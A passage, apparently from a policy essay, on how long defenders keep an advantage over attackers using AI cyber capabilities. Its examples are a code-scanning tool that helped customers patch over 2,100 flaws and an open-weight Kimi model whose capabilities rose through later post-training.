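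Leading developers could lengthen the window further by giving defenders new models months before the public and by making distillation harder. Shortening D would help just as much. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to wait for volunteers because they were repairing their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift of support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches installed, which now take most of the time.

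A theft or leak could cut the window to almost nothing. So could a new technique that makes published models much more capable, a danger Toner raised in 2025. K3.1 Pro is close to an example. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Moonshot had published K3's weights 100 days earlier, when the model could complete a simulated network attack only once in ten attempts. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have started the same further training that day. Before a model is published, evaluators therefore need to test what it could do after someone else improves it, and they need time and computing power to try such improvements themselves.
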